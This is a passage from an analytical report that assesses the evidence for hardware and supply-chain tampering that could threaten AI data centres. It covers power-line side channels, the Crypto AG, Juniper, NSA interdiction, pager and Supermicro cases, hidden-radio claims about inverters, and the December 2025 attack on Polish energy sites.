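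These rules are meant to prevent accidents. A UPS that meets them would stay connected during a real voltage dip, but it could still disconnect in response to a malicious command. The rules might help indirectly, because grid operators would hold records of each site's settings and could notice when a site's behaviour didn't match them.

### Could power equipment steal data?

Because model weights do not pass through power transformers or batteries, power equipment could help a thief only by carrying data that something else had stolen, or by revealing what the chips are doing through the power they use. People have suggested three ways this could happen, which are easy to confuse.

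**An undocumented radio** in power equipment could send stolen model weights out of the building. Press reports have described such radios in some Chinese inverters and batteries. A mobile-network modem sending 10 megabits per second could transmit a terabyte in about nine days, so the main obstacle would be getting the weights to the inverter. An attacker would have to compromise a server that holds the weights, then find a network connection from that server to the power equipment. If the operator keeps the two networks apart, the radio can transmit only data available to the inverter, such as how much power the site is using.

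The radio would be more useful to an attacker for sending commands to the equipment. A shutdown command is tiny and could arrive without crossing the operator's firewall. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from the rooms that hold the most sensitive systems and shield those rooms against radio signals, but large batteries and inverters usually stand outside them.

**Power measurements** reveal something about the work in progress. In synchronous training, the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together at every step. A service that answers users follows the time of day. Someone who could read the meters in the rack power units might be able to tell training from ordinary use, notice when a run crashed and estimate its size. The number of calculations is roughly

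*C* = *P* × *t* × *e*

where *P* is the power in watts, *t* is the time in seconds and *e* is the number of calculations per joule of energy. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts for 90 days and its chips manage 400 billion calculations per joule. The total is then about 3 × 10²⁶. A rival would find that number interesting, but could not build the model from it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using the same effect to verify agreements on AI, with power meters as one way for countries to check how much computing a data centre does. But they list predicting how much power a given AI task should draw as an open problem. A spy who did not know what the site was running would find power readings even harder to interpret.

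In 1999 Paul Kocher and colleagues published a method for working out a smart card's encryption key from small changes in its power use while it encrypted data. The method requires many readings during each operation, taken close to the chip. A rack power unit typically reports one reading every second or so for dozens of chips at once, which is far too coarse to recover a key this way.

**Malware that signals through power draw** needs a compromised computer and a sensor to pick up the signal. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel demonstrated such malware, called PowerHammer, in 2018. It needed no network connection. It made the computer's processor alternate between heavy load and idling, which changed the current in the power cable. A sensor clamped around the cable detected the pattern and turned it back into data.

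PowerHammer reached 1,000 bits per second with the sensor on the cable that fed the computer, but only 10 bits per second with the sensor at the building's electrical panel, where the currents of many devices mix. Sending a one-terabyte model would take 254 years at the faster rate and about 25,000 years at the slower one. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second at the faster rate and 26 seconds at the slower one.

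The researchers tested ordinary computers, not an AI cluster. In a data centre, the power use of thousands of other chips would mask much of the signal, and a UPS that converts all the current to direct current and back would smooth out fast changes before they reached the building's main supply. Thiergart and colleagues call for dedicated power conditioning for the same purpose. A compromised rack power unit would be better placed to receive the signal, because it sits on the servers' side of the UPS and already contains a sensor. But at one reading per second and one bit per reading, it would take more than four minutes to receive a key.

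Keys and passwords are therefore the only realistic targets for PowerHammer. Even then, malware that can read a key would normally send it out over the network, which is far quicker. Signalling through the power supply makes sense only if a site has cut its most sensitive computers off from every outside network.

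## What is the evidence of tampering with networking and computing hardware?

Most of the attacks described so far were built by researchers in laboratories or inferred from how the devices work. There are far fewer cases of someone tampering with equipment that a customer then used, and the evidence for them varies widely.

The best evidence of tampering is an attacker's own documents or admission. Independent technical analysis can be just as convincing about what an attacker changed, but it seldom identifies the attacker. An official's assertion is weaker if nobody publishes the facts behind it. Anonymous sources alone are the weakest evidence, because outsiders cannot check what they say. The evidence that tampering occurred may be stronger or weaker than the evidence of who did it, so the table grades the two separately.

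| Case | Evidence of tampering | Evidence of who did it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG cipher machines, from 1970 | Attackers' internal history, Swiss inquiry | The same | Leak |
| NSA interception of network equipment, 2010 | Attacker's document | The same | Leak |
| Juniper ScreenOS, 2012–2015 | Maker's admission, independent analysis | Maker's assertion; anonymous sources for China | Maker's code review |
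| Hezbollah's pagers, 2024 | Admission, photographs | Admission | Israel set them off |
| iLOBleed in HPE servers, 2021 | Analysis by one security firm | None | Wiped disks |
| AMI MegaRAC flaw, 2025 | Official assertion that attackers used it | None | US government list |
| Supermicro boards, 2018 and 2021 reports | Mainly anonymous sources | The same | Press |
| Huawei update in Australia, 2012 | Mainly anonymous sources | The same | Press |

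### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. In 1970 American intelligence and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly became joint owners. They rigged machines so that they could read the messages, and more than 120 countries bought the company's products, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*

The main evidence is a history of just under 100 pages that the American agencies wrote after 2000 with German help. Journalists obtained it and reported parts of it in February 2020. The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, then obtained a copy and searched government files. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the committee accepted the history as authentic, although it found mistakes about Switzerland. It also found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993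 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported "weak" machines.

In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told Swiss police that German and American intelligence owned the company, and that it was building weaknesses into machines for export. The Swiss army's signals office suggested examining a suspect machine from abroad, but took until 1982 to get one. A year later, the office's engineers had noticed that the machine's circuits did not match its user manual, but they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

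The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had jailed a Crypto AG salesman for nine months on suspicion of spying. They interviewed him and 20 other people connected with the firm. Only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the police dropped the case.

A state may control a manufacturer for decades to read its customers' secrets, as happened with Crypto AG. The owners controlled the design, so they did not need to add parts or intercept shipments, and they could choose whom to spy on. The GPDel believes Swiss authorities never received machines with weakened encryption, partly because they could inspect the equipment and influence its design. Customers abroad had no influence over the design.

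### The NSA's intercepted shipments

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA article that Edward Snowden leaked, describes interdiction step by step. The agency and its partners intercept a shipment of servers or routers and take it to a secret location. Staff install a "beacon implant" in each device, repack it and send it on. Once the device is running, the beacon contacts the NSA, which can then use it to explore the network. The article, written by a manager in the NSA unit, calls such operations some of the unit's most productive.

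One shipment was going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which wanted the devices for its internet backbone. After several months, a beacon contacted the NSA. The agency then discovered that the country's mobile network used the same backbone, and began collecting records of who called whom and where they were. It also gained access to equipment that carried the calls.

The article's text does not name Cisco. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) explains that the connection comes from photographs of staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later shipped some equipment to false addresses to make interception harder. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* says the document contains no information about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked.

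*JETPLOW* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces a leaked NSA catalogue's entry on a firmware implant for two ranges of Cisco firewalls. The implant changes the operating system as the firewall starts, and can install a lasting backdoor.

These documents contradict Quinn's claim that nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware. The result for the customer in Syria was the same whether the beacons were chips or code, but the article does not specify which they were, so the claim could be right if "implant" means only an added chip.

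### Juniper's altered code

In December 2015, the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and government agencies used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between sites. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the firmware to work out what had happened.

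ScreenOS made its encryption keys with a random number generator called Dual EC. The generator uses two public points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret internal number *s* that changes at every step. From the current number *s*₁, it computes an output *r*₁ and the next internal number *s*₂:

*r*₁ = x(*s*₁*Q*)

*s*₂ = x(*s*₁*P*)

Here x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. The danger is that whoever chooses *Q* may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can multiply the point behind the output by *d*:

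*d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*

This gives the generator's next internal number, which determines all its later output. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the output's 32 bytes when it set up an encrypted connection, so an eavesdropper had to try only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities for the other two.

Juniper said in 2013 that a second generator scrambled this output before anything used it, but because of a programming error from 2008, the second generator never ran. In 2012, someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* with a different point. Juniper shipped the altered code in official releases for more than three years.

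To check that the attack worked, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed firmware with their own value of *Q*. They could then decrypt individual connections using only recorded traffic. The altered generator's output looked just as random as before, so testing the output could not have exposed the change. A laboratory that certified ScreenOS had also failed to notice that one of its random number generators never ran.

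The evidence of tampering in the Juniper case is excellent, but the evidence of who did it is weaker. Juniper's lawyer told Senator Ron Wyden in 2020 that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" appeared to be responsible, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*. In 2021 Bloomberg blamed APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

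The same report said the hackers returned in 2014 and made another change. But Checkoway and colleagues found a secret administrator password in a release from April 2013. Unless these were different changes, one of the dates is wrong.

An American agency, the NSA, may have made this tampering easier. Press reports based on Snowden's documents strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual EC so that the agency could break it. Former Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the company adopted Dual EC to please a large customer, and that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to its use. Juniper used its own *Q* instead of the standard one and has never explained how it chose the value. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone could exploit Juniper's original *Q*. If someone could, the intruders took over an existing backdoor by changing little more than that value.

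### The pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters' *How Israel’s bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024). That November, the Israeli prime minister's office confirmed that he had approved the pager attack, according to DW's *Netanyahu says he approved Lebanon pager attacks* (2024).

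Israeli agents created a new pager model with explosives inside its battery pack and sold it under the name of a real Taiwanese brand. The brand's chairman says he had licensed the name and knew nothing of the plot. The agents also set up online shops that listed the unfamiliar battery to make it seem genuine. Western security officials considered posts about the battery on two battery forums to be part of the deception. Someone then offered the pagers to Hezbollah and kept lowering the price until its buyer agreed.

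Hezbollah checked pagers from the delivery with airport security scanners, which found nothing suspicious. Its members later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly, because the explosives had taken up part of the space, but the group was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

The walkie-talkies had been in place much longer than the pagers. An Israeli agent said that part of the operation had begun ten years earlier, Fortune (2024) reported. Officials quoted in Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* said workers assembled the pagers in Israel under the supervision of Mossad, the country's foreign intelligence agency, and that a marketing official who dealt with Hezbollah did not know this.

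The pager attack on Hezbollah shows that a state will sabotage ordinary electronic products, even if this kills many people, and will leave them dormant for years. The same method would be harder to use against a large data centre. Hezbollah bought an obscure model through a middleman, and no other customer had reason to take one apart. A cloud company that buys the same transceivers as its competitors, directly from a known maker, would be harder to fool with an invented product. A company that buys spare parts from an unfamiliar reseller would be in a position closer to Hezbollah's.

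### Supermicro

Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report on Supermicro server boards is the case people cite most often as proof of Chinese hardware tampering, but its evidence is much weaker. EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018) repeats Bloomberg's description of the alleged implant, a chip "not much bigger than a grain of rice". Amazon and Apple had both supposedly found such chips in 2015. Fleishman (2018) notes in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* that Bloomberg's sources were anonymous people in companies and the US government.

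Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cyber security agency said they had "no reason to doubt" Apple's denial, according to MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* (2018). Rob Joyce, a senior NSA adviser, said "we're just befuddled".

Supermicro then commissioned an audit from the investigations firm Nardello & Co, according to a person familiar with it who spoke to Menn (2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). The firm tested current boards and models sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware (Cluley, *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards*). This is evidence against a widespread implant, but weaker evidence against an attack on a few chosen boards. Supermicro also published little about the firm's methods.

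Bloomberg's *The Long Hack* made broader allegations in February 2021. According to Data Center Dynamics, it alleged that the Defense Department had found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending data to China because of tampered Supermicro boards, that the FBI had begun investigating in 2012, and that Intel had suffered a similar attack in 2014. The new article quoted some former officials by name. One of them, Jay Tabb of the FBI, said China had "been doing this for a long time", but he would not discuss the details of the FBI's investigation.

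Supermicro (2021) defended itself by quoting an NSA statement that the agency could not confirm the incident. That statement does not show the incident didn't happen, but neither article came with a technical report that outsiders could check.

The biggest problem with Bloomberg's story is the lack of a physical example. Supermicro's chief executive said in 2018 that nobody had shown the company a board with an unauthorised chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro*, and eight years later nobody has published one. The government could have kept its own boards secret, but Bloomberg reported that private companies had them too, and a visible chip is easy to photograph. The prototypes described earlier show that such an implant could work, but they are not evidence that China used one.

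### Huawei

In December 2021, Bloomberg reported that a Chinese operation had used a software update from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, to spy on an Australian telephone company in 2012. The update supposedly reprogrammed equipment to record its traffic and send it to China, then deleted itself after a few days. Bloomberg said nearly two dozen former national security officials had confirmed being briefed on the incident. According to the story, Chinese intelligence had recruited technicians who maintained the equipment, and Bloomberg found no sign that Huawei's leaders knew. Huawei denied the allegation.

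Having two dozen sources makes it less likely that one person invented the story, but they may all have heard the same account from the same agencies, in which case they are closer to one source. No government has published the update. If the story is true, it is the clearest example of a supplier's maintenance staff sending malicious code to a customer.

US officials made another claim in February 2020, telling the Wall Street Journal on the record that Huawei could secretly enter mobile networks through connections reserved for police wiretaps. They published no evidence that Huawei had done so, and the company denied this claim as well.

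The evidence from Britain is more useful because engineers there spent years checking Huawei's equipment. In 2010 the company opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where staff with British security clearance examined its products and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and a board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later supervised it.

The UK board that oversees Huawei's Cyber Security Evaluation Centre harshly criticised the company's engineering in its 2019 report. In one product, the centre's staff found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and some were old and known to be vulnerable. A company with that many copies will probably miss some when it fixes a flaw. The board could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment was safe to use. However, the National Cyber Security Centre said it did not believe the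 defects came from Chinese state interference.

The centre's work does not clear Huawei completely. Huawei's process for building software from source code was so disorganised that the centre could not reliably confirm that the code it had examined was the code running on British networks. The centre also could not tell from the code alone whether a flaw was deliberate. The defects would have helped any competent attacker, including Chinese spies.

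An Italian case shows how the word "backdoor" can mislead. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found hidden backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier. Vodafone replied that these included Telnet, a remote-login service that manufacturers commonly use for testing, and that the Telnet service could not be reached from the internet. Bloomberg and Vodafone agreed that Vodafone had found a security problem but disagreed about what to call it.

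### Baseboard management controllers

Attackers have compromised the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that control servers. In December 2021, the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz published an analysis of malware it called iLOBleed, which it had found in the BMC firmware of servers made by the American company HPE. The malware repeatedly wiped the servers' disks. It also blocked firmware updates while falsely reporting that they had succeeded, so an owner who tried to remove it could believe it was gone.

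Amnpardaz had no evidence that HPE put the malware in the firmware. An outsider could have installed it through known flaws in older versions. Amnpardaz did not identify the attacker, and the evidence comes mainly from its own analysis. Perhaps most worryingly, an attacker who had quietly copied data instead of destroying disks might never have given anyone a reason to examine the firmware.

A later case could affect many more servers. AMI, another American company, makes BMC software called MegaRAC, which many server manufacturers use. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker skip the login and take control of the server. In June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not name the victims or the attackers,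 or describe the attacks.

Attackers have broken into routers in similar ways. Also in 2025, the security firm Mandiant reported that a China-based espionage group had exploited a flaw in Juniper's routers, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know About China-Linked Juniper Router Attacks*. In all three cases, the attackers appear to have compromised equipment after its owner installed it, without the manufacturer's help, so none is evidence of tampering in a factory.

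### Transceivers and AI data centres

No public case of tampering involves an optical transceiver, and Quinn notes that the FCC cites no example in the fact sheet that warns about them. No public case shows that anyone altered networking or computing hardware before it was delivered to an AI data centre, either. CISA did not name the victims of the MegaRAC flaw, so some may have run AI servers, but those attacks would be break-ins through a vulnerability, not tampering before delivery.

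How much this absence shows depends on how likely it is that tampering would have become public. Let *p* be the probability that you would have given to tampering before checking for public cases, and *q* the chance that any such tampering would be public by now. After finding no case, the probability should fall to

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If four out of five such operations become public (*q* = 80%), finding none reduces the probability to 2.2%. If one in ten becomes public (*q* = 10%), finding none reduces it only to 9.1%. These numbers are examples to show how much the reduction depends on *q*.

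The well-supported cases suggest that *q* can be low. Leaks exposed Crypto AG and the NSA's interceptions, Juniper found its altered code itself, and Israel revealed the tampering with Hezbollah's pagers by detonating them. No customer in these cases exposed the tampering by inspecting what it had bought. Hezbollah inspected its pagers but did not find the tampering, and Swiss engineers who examined a suspect machine could not reach a conclusion. The list omits operations that are still secret, so the real record of detection is probably worse.

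There has also been little time for any tampering with transceivers to come to light. Most of the fast ones in AI data centres are only a few years old, while Crypto AG's secret lasted for decades. Operators rarely open a working module, and inspecting its chips properly would destroy them. A government that found an altered module might keep quiet to protect its sources or to watch the attacker. Bloomberg's *The Long Hack*, as quoted by Tsai (2021), claims that US officials did this with Supermicro, but that claim is as weakly supported as the rest of the story.

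Other considerations raise *q*. The US government has campaigned against Chinese equipment for more than a decade, and one altered module would help its case more than further warnings about hypothetical tampering. The government could release a photograph or technical description without revealing how it got the module. American competitors would also gain from finding one, and they have the skill to take apart their rivals' products.

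The chance of discovery also depends on what the tampering does. A mass shutdown would have left thousands of failed modules to examine, and regular theft would have involved other devices that investigators could check. The absence of cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has carried out a large, visible attack through transceivers, but poor evidence about dormant hardware trojans, which would cause no incident until someone used them.

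## What is the evidence of tampering with power equipment?

The best-known allegation about power equipment comes from two anonymous people. They told Reuters, in a story published on 14 May 2025 and reprinted by TechCentral, that US experts had found "rogue communication devices" in some Chinese solar inverters. The experts take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems, and they found devices that were not listed in the product documents. Only one of the two people said that experts had also found unlisted devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months.

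Both people thought the devices could let someone bypass the firewalls that utilities use to stop inverters from communicating directly with China. One called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". Neither would name the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not find out how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. It gave no part numbers and did not report seeing a device.

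The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discoveries. A spokesman said there were problems with how manufacturers disclose what their products can do, and that such functions "may not have malicious intent". The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements".

Trade groups took the story more seriously. The head of the US Solar Energy Industries Association said the story gave Congress another reason to keep tax credits for domestic manufacturing, according to PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025). The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese companies, called for an EU investigation. The trade publication pv magazine said it could not verify the report, and an engineer at the consultancy Kiwa PI Berlin told the magazine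 to take it "with a grain of salt". Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

### What officials have said since

Several arms of the US government then repeated the claim. On 20 August 2025 the Federal Highway Administration warned about the inverters and batteries that power road signs and traffic cameras, The Independent reported. The agency said that undocumented cellular radios had been found "in certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and battery management systems, according to Slashdot's *US Warns Hidden Radios May Be Embedded In Solar-Powered Highway Infrastructure*. A congressional letter released by the Office of Rep. Fulcher (2025) treated the Reuters story as fact.

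The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (January 2026) describes the news reports as "corroborated" by the Department of Energy. But the department's report it cites is about battery storage and dates from November 2024, six months before the Reuters story. The department could not have checked that story in its report, though the report may draw on some of the same discoveries.

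The department's national laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documents, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). The department judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional". Reuters reporter Groom, who also saw the unpublished analysis, quotes its conclusion that there was "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality". The analysis is dated 20 January 2026, nine days before the rail regulator's alert, which does not mention it.

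This is the most direct evidence available, and it weakens the original claim about inverters considerably. It does not rule out a rare backdoor. If the laboratories had picked 30 inverters at random and found no backdoor in any of them, the largest share *f* of backdoored inverters still consistent with that result (at the usual 95% confidence) would be given by

(1 − *f*)³⁰ = 0.05

which makes *f* about 9.5%. The number of different models matters more than the number of units, because a maker normally puts the same board in every unit of a model. Neither news account gives the number of models, or says whether the 30 included the inverters that Reuters' sources had described.

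Both accounts also describe an inspection of inverters only, so the claim about cellular radios in batteries still depends on one anonymous source and on government warnings without technical details. When the FCC (2026) restricted new foreign-made inverters that July, it cited what their remote connections "could enable" but did not identify any device that anyone had found.

The trade group Green Power Denmark said in June 2025 that undocumented components in energy equipment imported into Denmark had nothing to do with the American reports or with solar power, according to pv magazine. News of the components had briefly seemed to support the Reuters story when it emerged in May.

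### How a radio could get there innocently

A manufacturer that sells inverters in many countries may design one circuit board for all of them, even though some customers want Wi-Fi, some want a mobile connection and others want neither. Making one board and leaving the radio switched off can be cheaper than making three versions. Many small processors also have a built-in radio. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that manufacturers use such common chips to cut inventory and development costs.

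The Department of Energy's analysis supports this explanation. It notes that "as built" documents often list only the communication features that the maker has activated. An engineer who compared the board with those documents would find an undocumented radio even though nobody had tried to hide it.

An unused radio could still be dangerous if a later firmware update turned it on. To tell a leftover part from a backdoor, investigators would need to know whether the radio can work, what it can control and whether anyone hid it. The table lists some checks based on how such devices work.

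| What to check | Suggests a leftover part | Suggests a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna and SIM | Missing | Present, though the customer ordered no mobile connection |
| Firmware | No code that uses the radio | Code that hides the radio from the owner or waits for a secret signal |
| Link to the controls | None | The radio can deliver commands that shut off the power |
| Similar models | The maker advertises the same radio in another version | The radio appears only in units for certain customers |
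| Traffic | None | Messages to a server that the maker has not disclosed |

A single finding would rarely show whether equipment had been tampered with. A modem installed for remote maintenance needs an antenna, a SIM and access to the controls, and a careless maker might forget to list it. Code written to conceal the modem would be much harder to explain innocently.

Traffic records could help test the battery claim. Another commenter on the same post noted that a cellular radio in the United States has to use an American network, so the network's operator could see it connecting. There would be a record of any radio that had been sending data to China, but not of one that had never been switched on.

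### The transformer at Sandia

In an older case, the US government took a Chinese transformer away for examination. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity, had ordered it from Jiangsu Huapeng for its Ault substation in Colorado. Federal officials took control of it at the Port of Houston in summer 2019 and sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *The plot thickens* (Alrich, 2020). The manufacturer's US representative told the Journal that the company did not know what happened to the transformer after it arrived, according to Transformer Technology.

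The government has not explained the seizure, and the results of Sandia's inspection are classified, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *The U.S. electric industry is not responding to cyber-vulnerable Chinese equipment*. The same article states as fact that President Trump issued his May 2020 order on foreign grid equipment in response to hardware backdoors found in a large Chinese-made transformer. The order came less than a year after the seizure, but that timing does not show that anyone had found a backdoor.

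The best evidence for a backdoor comes from Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programmes at the National Security Council. "They found hardware that was put into that," he said in a July 2021 interview, which the grid security campaigner Mabee (2021) quoted in a complaint to the federal energy regulator. In a longer version of the quotation, published by the advocacy site Secure the Grid, Saddler indicates that the hardware gave somebody in China some kind of access. He spoke under his own name, and his former job makes it plausible that he knew the results. But he is one person describing a classified report from memory, and nobody has published a document or photograph that supports him.

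Some later accounts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Industrial Cyber's *Chinese transformers in critical electric sector confirmed by two US administrations* presents Saddler's remark alongside a 2021 intelligence estimate. The passage it quotes from the estimate is a general warning about dependence on one supplier. It says China's lead in advanced grid components "creates cyber vulnerability risks" but does not mention the transformer at Sandia.

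It is also unclear what the hardware could have been. Alrich (2020), in *Joe Weiss solves the mystery!*, asks what anyone could plant in a transformer that would threaten the grid. The most likely place for it would be the attached electronics, but it is not publicly known which electronics this unit had.

Later events at the Ault substation give some reason to doubt that a backdoor was found. Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today* reports that the agency had bought two transformers from Jiangsu Huapeng for the substation. By May 2021 a large Chinese-made transformer was operating there, according to Bardin (2021), who wrote to the Department of Energy about it. If Sandia had found a backdoor in one of the two, the agency would probably not have switched on the other unless it had first replaced the suspect electronics or had not been told of the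 finding.

### Deye's disabled inverters

In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Early reports blamed Sol-Ark, an American company that sells Deye-built inverters under its own name. Sol-Ark replied that the affected units carried Deye's brand and that unauthorised sellers had brought them into the country, according to heise online's *Photovoltaics*.

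Deye told the German site that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. It said its contracts forbid distributors from selling models in the United States that lack an American safety certificate. Each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and automatically displays the message if the check fails. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, noted that the messages also mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests that Deye was protecting its business arrangements as well as enforcing safety rules.

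Deye said the message had appeared on "a few" inverters, all in the United States, but BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* cites reports from three countries. According to BornCity, inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check probably depended on a server, and whoever ran the server could decide which inverters worked. The effect on a homeowner is much the same whether an employee disabled the inverter that day or wrote the rule months earlier.

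Deye's updates have stopped inverters in Germany too. Deye had left a required safety relay out of some small models and later supplied it in a separate box. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, some inverters, mostly ones without the box, stopped feeding electricity into the grid after an automatic firmware update. The update installed even where owners had blocked one internet address in their firewalls.

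These cases are much better documented than the hidden radios. Many owners saw their inverters stop, and Deye itself described the authorisation check. There is no sign that the Chinese government was involved, and Deye had ordinary commercial and legal reasons for what it did. But a government able to give Deye orders could use the same functions to turn off inverters during a conflict. It would not need a hidden radio, because the owners had already connected the inverters to the internet.

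### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged equipment at energy sites across Poland and also hit a manufacturing company. The national computer emergency team's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (CERT Polska, 2026) and a later follow-up reconstruct most of what happened.

| Target | Way in | What the attackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
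| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Remote login on a firewall | Disabled controllers and communication devices | Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating |
| Heat and power plant with nearly 500,000 customers | Remote login on a firewall | Tried to wipe the plant's computers | Security software blocked the attack |
| Heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents | A wind farm's mobile router | Stopped industrial controllers | A steam turbine shut down briefly; customers kept their heat and power |

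Every wind and solar farm the attackers entered had a FortiGate, a firewall from the American company Fortinet through which staff could log in remotely. Anyone on the internet could reach the login page, and a password was enough to get in. Energy companies often reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many of them. Some of the firewalls had gone for long periods without fixes for known vulnerabilities. The attackers erased the firewalls' records, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how they entered each site.

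Once inside, the attackers found controllers that still had the factory password. They loaded corrupted firmware onto some, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. Some of the controllers could have checked the firmware for a valid digital signature, but nobody had switched that feature on. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. They had enough access to interrupt generation, but CERT Polska concluded that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

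The attackers reached the smaller heating plant through a private mobile network, and CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. Utilities often give substations a SIM card for such a network, which is closed to the public. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) explains that the attackers got onto the network through a router at a wind farm. They then found one of the heating plant's controllers, which again had the factory password, and went through it into the plant's own network. The mobile network should have stopped one customer's device from contacting another's, but CERT Polska found that this misconfiguration is common in Poland.

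The plant's staff first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance that day. The staff had already begun repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, and quickly had the plant running again. But resetting the damaged controllers erased their logs. CERT Polska took more than three months to trace the attackers' route, using records from the mobile network operator.

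CERT Polska linked the servers used in the attack to Static Tundra, a group that analysts connect to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security firms ESET and Dragos attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group. The attackers needed no help from the manufacturers, and none of the manufacturers that CERT Polska names is Chinese.

### From solar farms to data centres

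None of these cases involved a data centre. The closest is an allegation from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. According to Oligarch Watch, Gladstone staff told Time magazine in April 2025 about an attack on an "unnamed component" of an AI data centre that could have shut the site down for months. They did not identify the site or the attacker. The component could have been a transformer, a cooling pump or something else, made in any country.

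Gladstone also wrote that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". The only publicly known case this could refer to is the transformer at Sandia, and the evidence for it is one former official's word. Data-centre operators who cite such claims may be treating an unconfirmed report as a confirmed one.

The Deye case applies most directly to the inverters in battery storage systems beside data centres. The products that failed Deye's check had reached homeowners through unauthorised sellers. A data centre that buys directly from a maker is less likely to fail such a check, and can have the contract state what would make the equipment stop. The contract would not help much if the Chinese government ordered the maker to violate it.

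The Polish attack is relevant to data centres because the substation that connects one to the grid may contain the same kinds of controllers, relays and mobile routers as a wind farm's substation, and the utility may own some of them. If the utility puts all its sites on one poorly separated mobile network, an attacker could reach the data centre's substation through a distant wind farm with a weak password. Losing contact with the utility would not stop the AI chips, and even if the attacker opened a breaker, the site would normally switch to backup power. Data centres usually have staff on site around the clock, unlike most of the Polish substations, so they could probably respond as quickly as the heating plant did.

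There is much less evidence about the power equipment closest to the chips. The Department of Energy's laboratories inspected inverters from the power grid, so their results are little help in judging whether a UPS or a rack power unit contains a hidden radio.

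## Is equipment riskier because of where it was made?

Nobody has published proof of a Chinese backdoor in a transceiver or an inverter, so the case against Chinese equipment is mainly a prediction about what the Chinese government could do with it. The prediction has four premises:

1. The government can compel a Chinese company to help it.
2. The company can alter the equipment, or update it after delivery.
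3. The government would accept the commercial cost if someone found out.
4. The buyer could not detect the change.

All four have to hold for the same device. The argument barely applies to a transformer without electronics, for example.

### Can China compel its companies?

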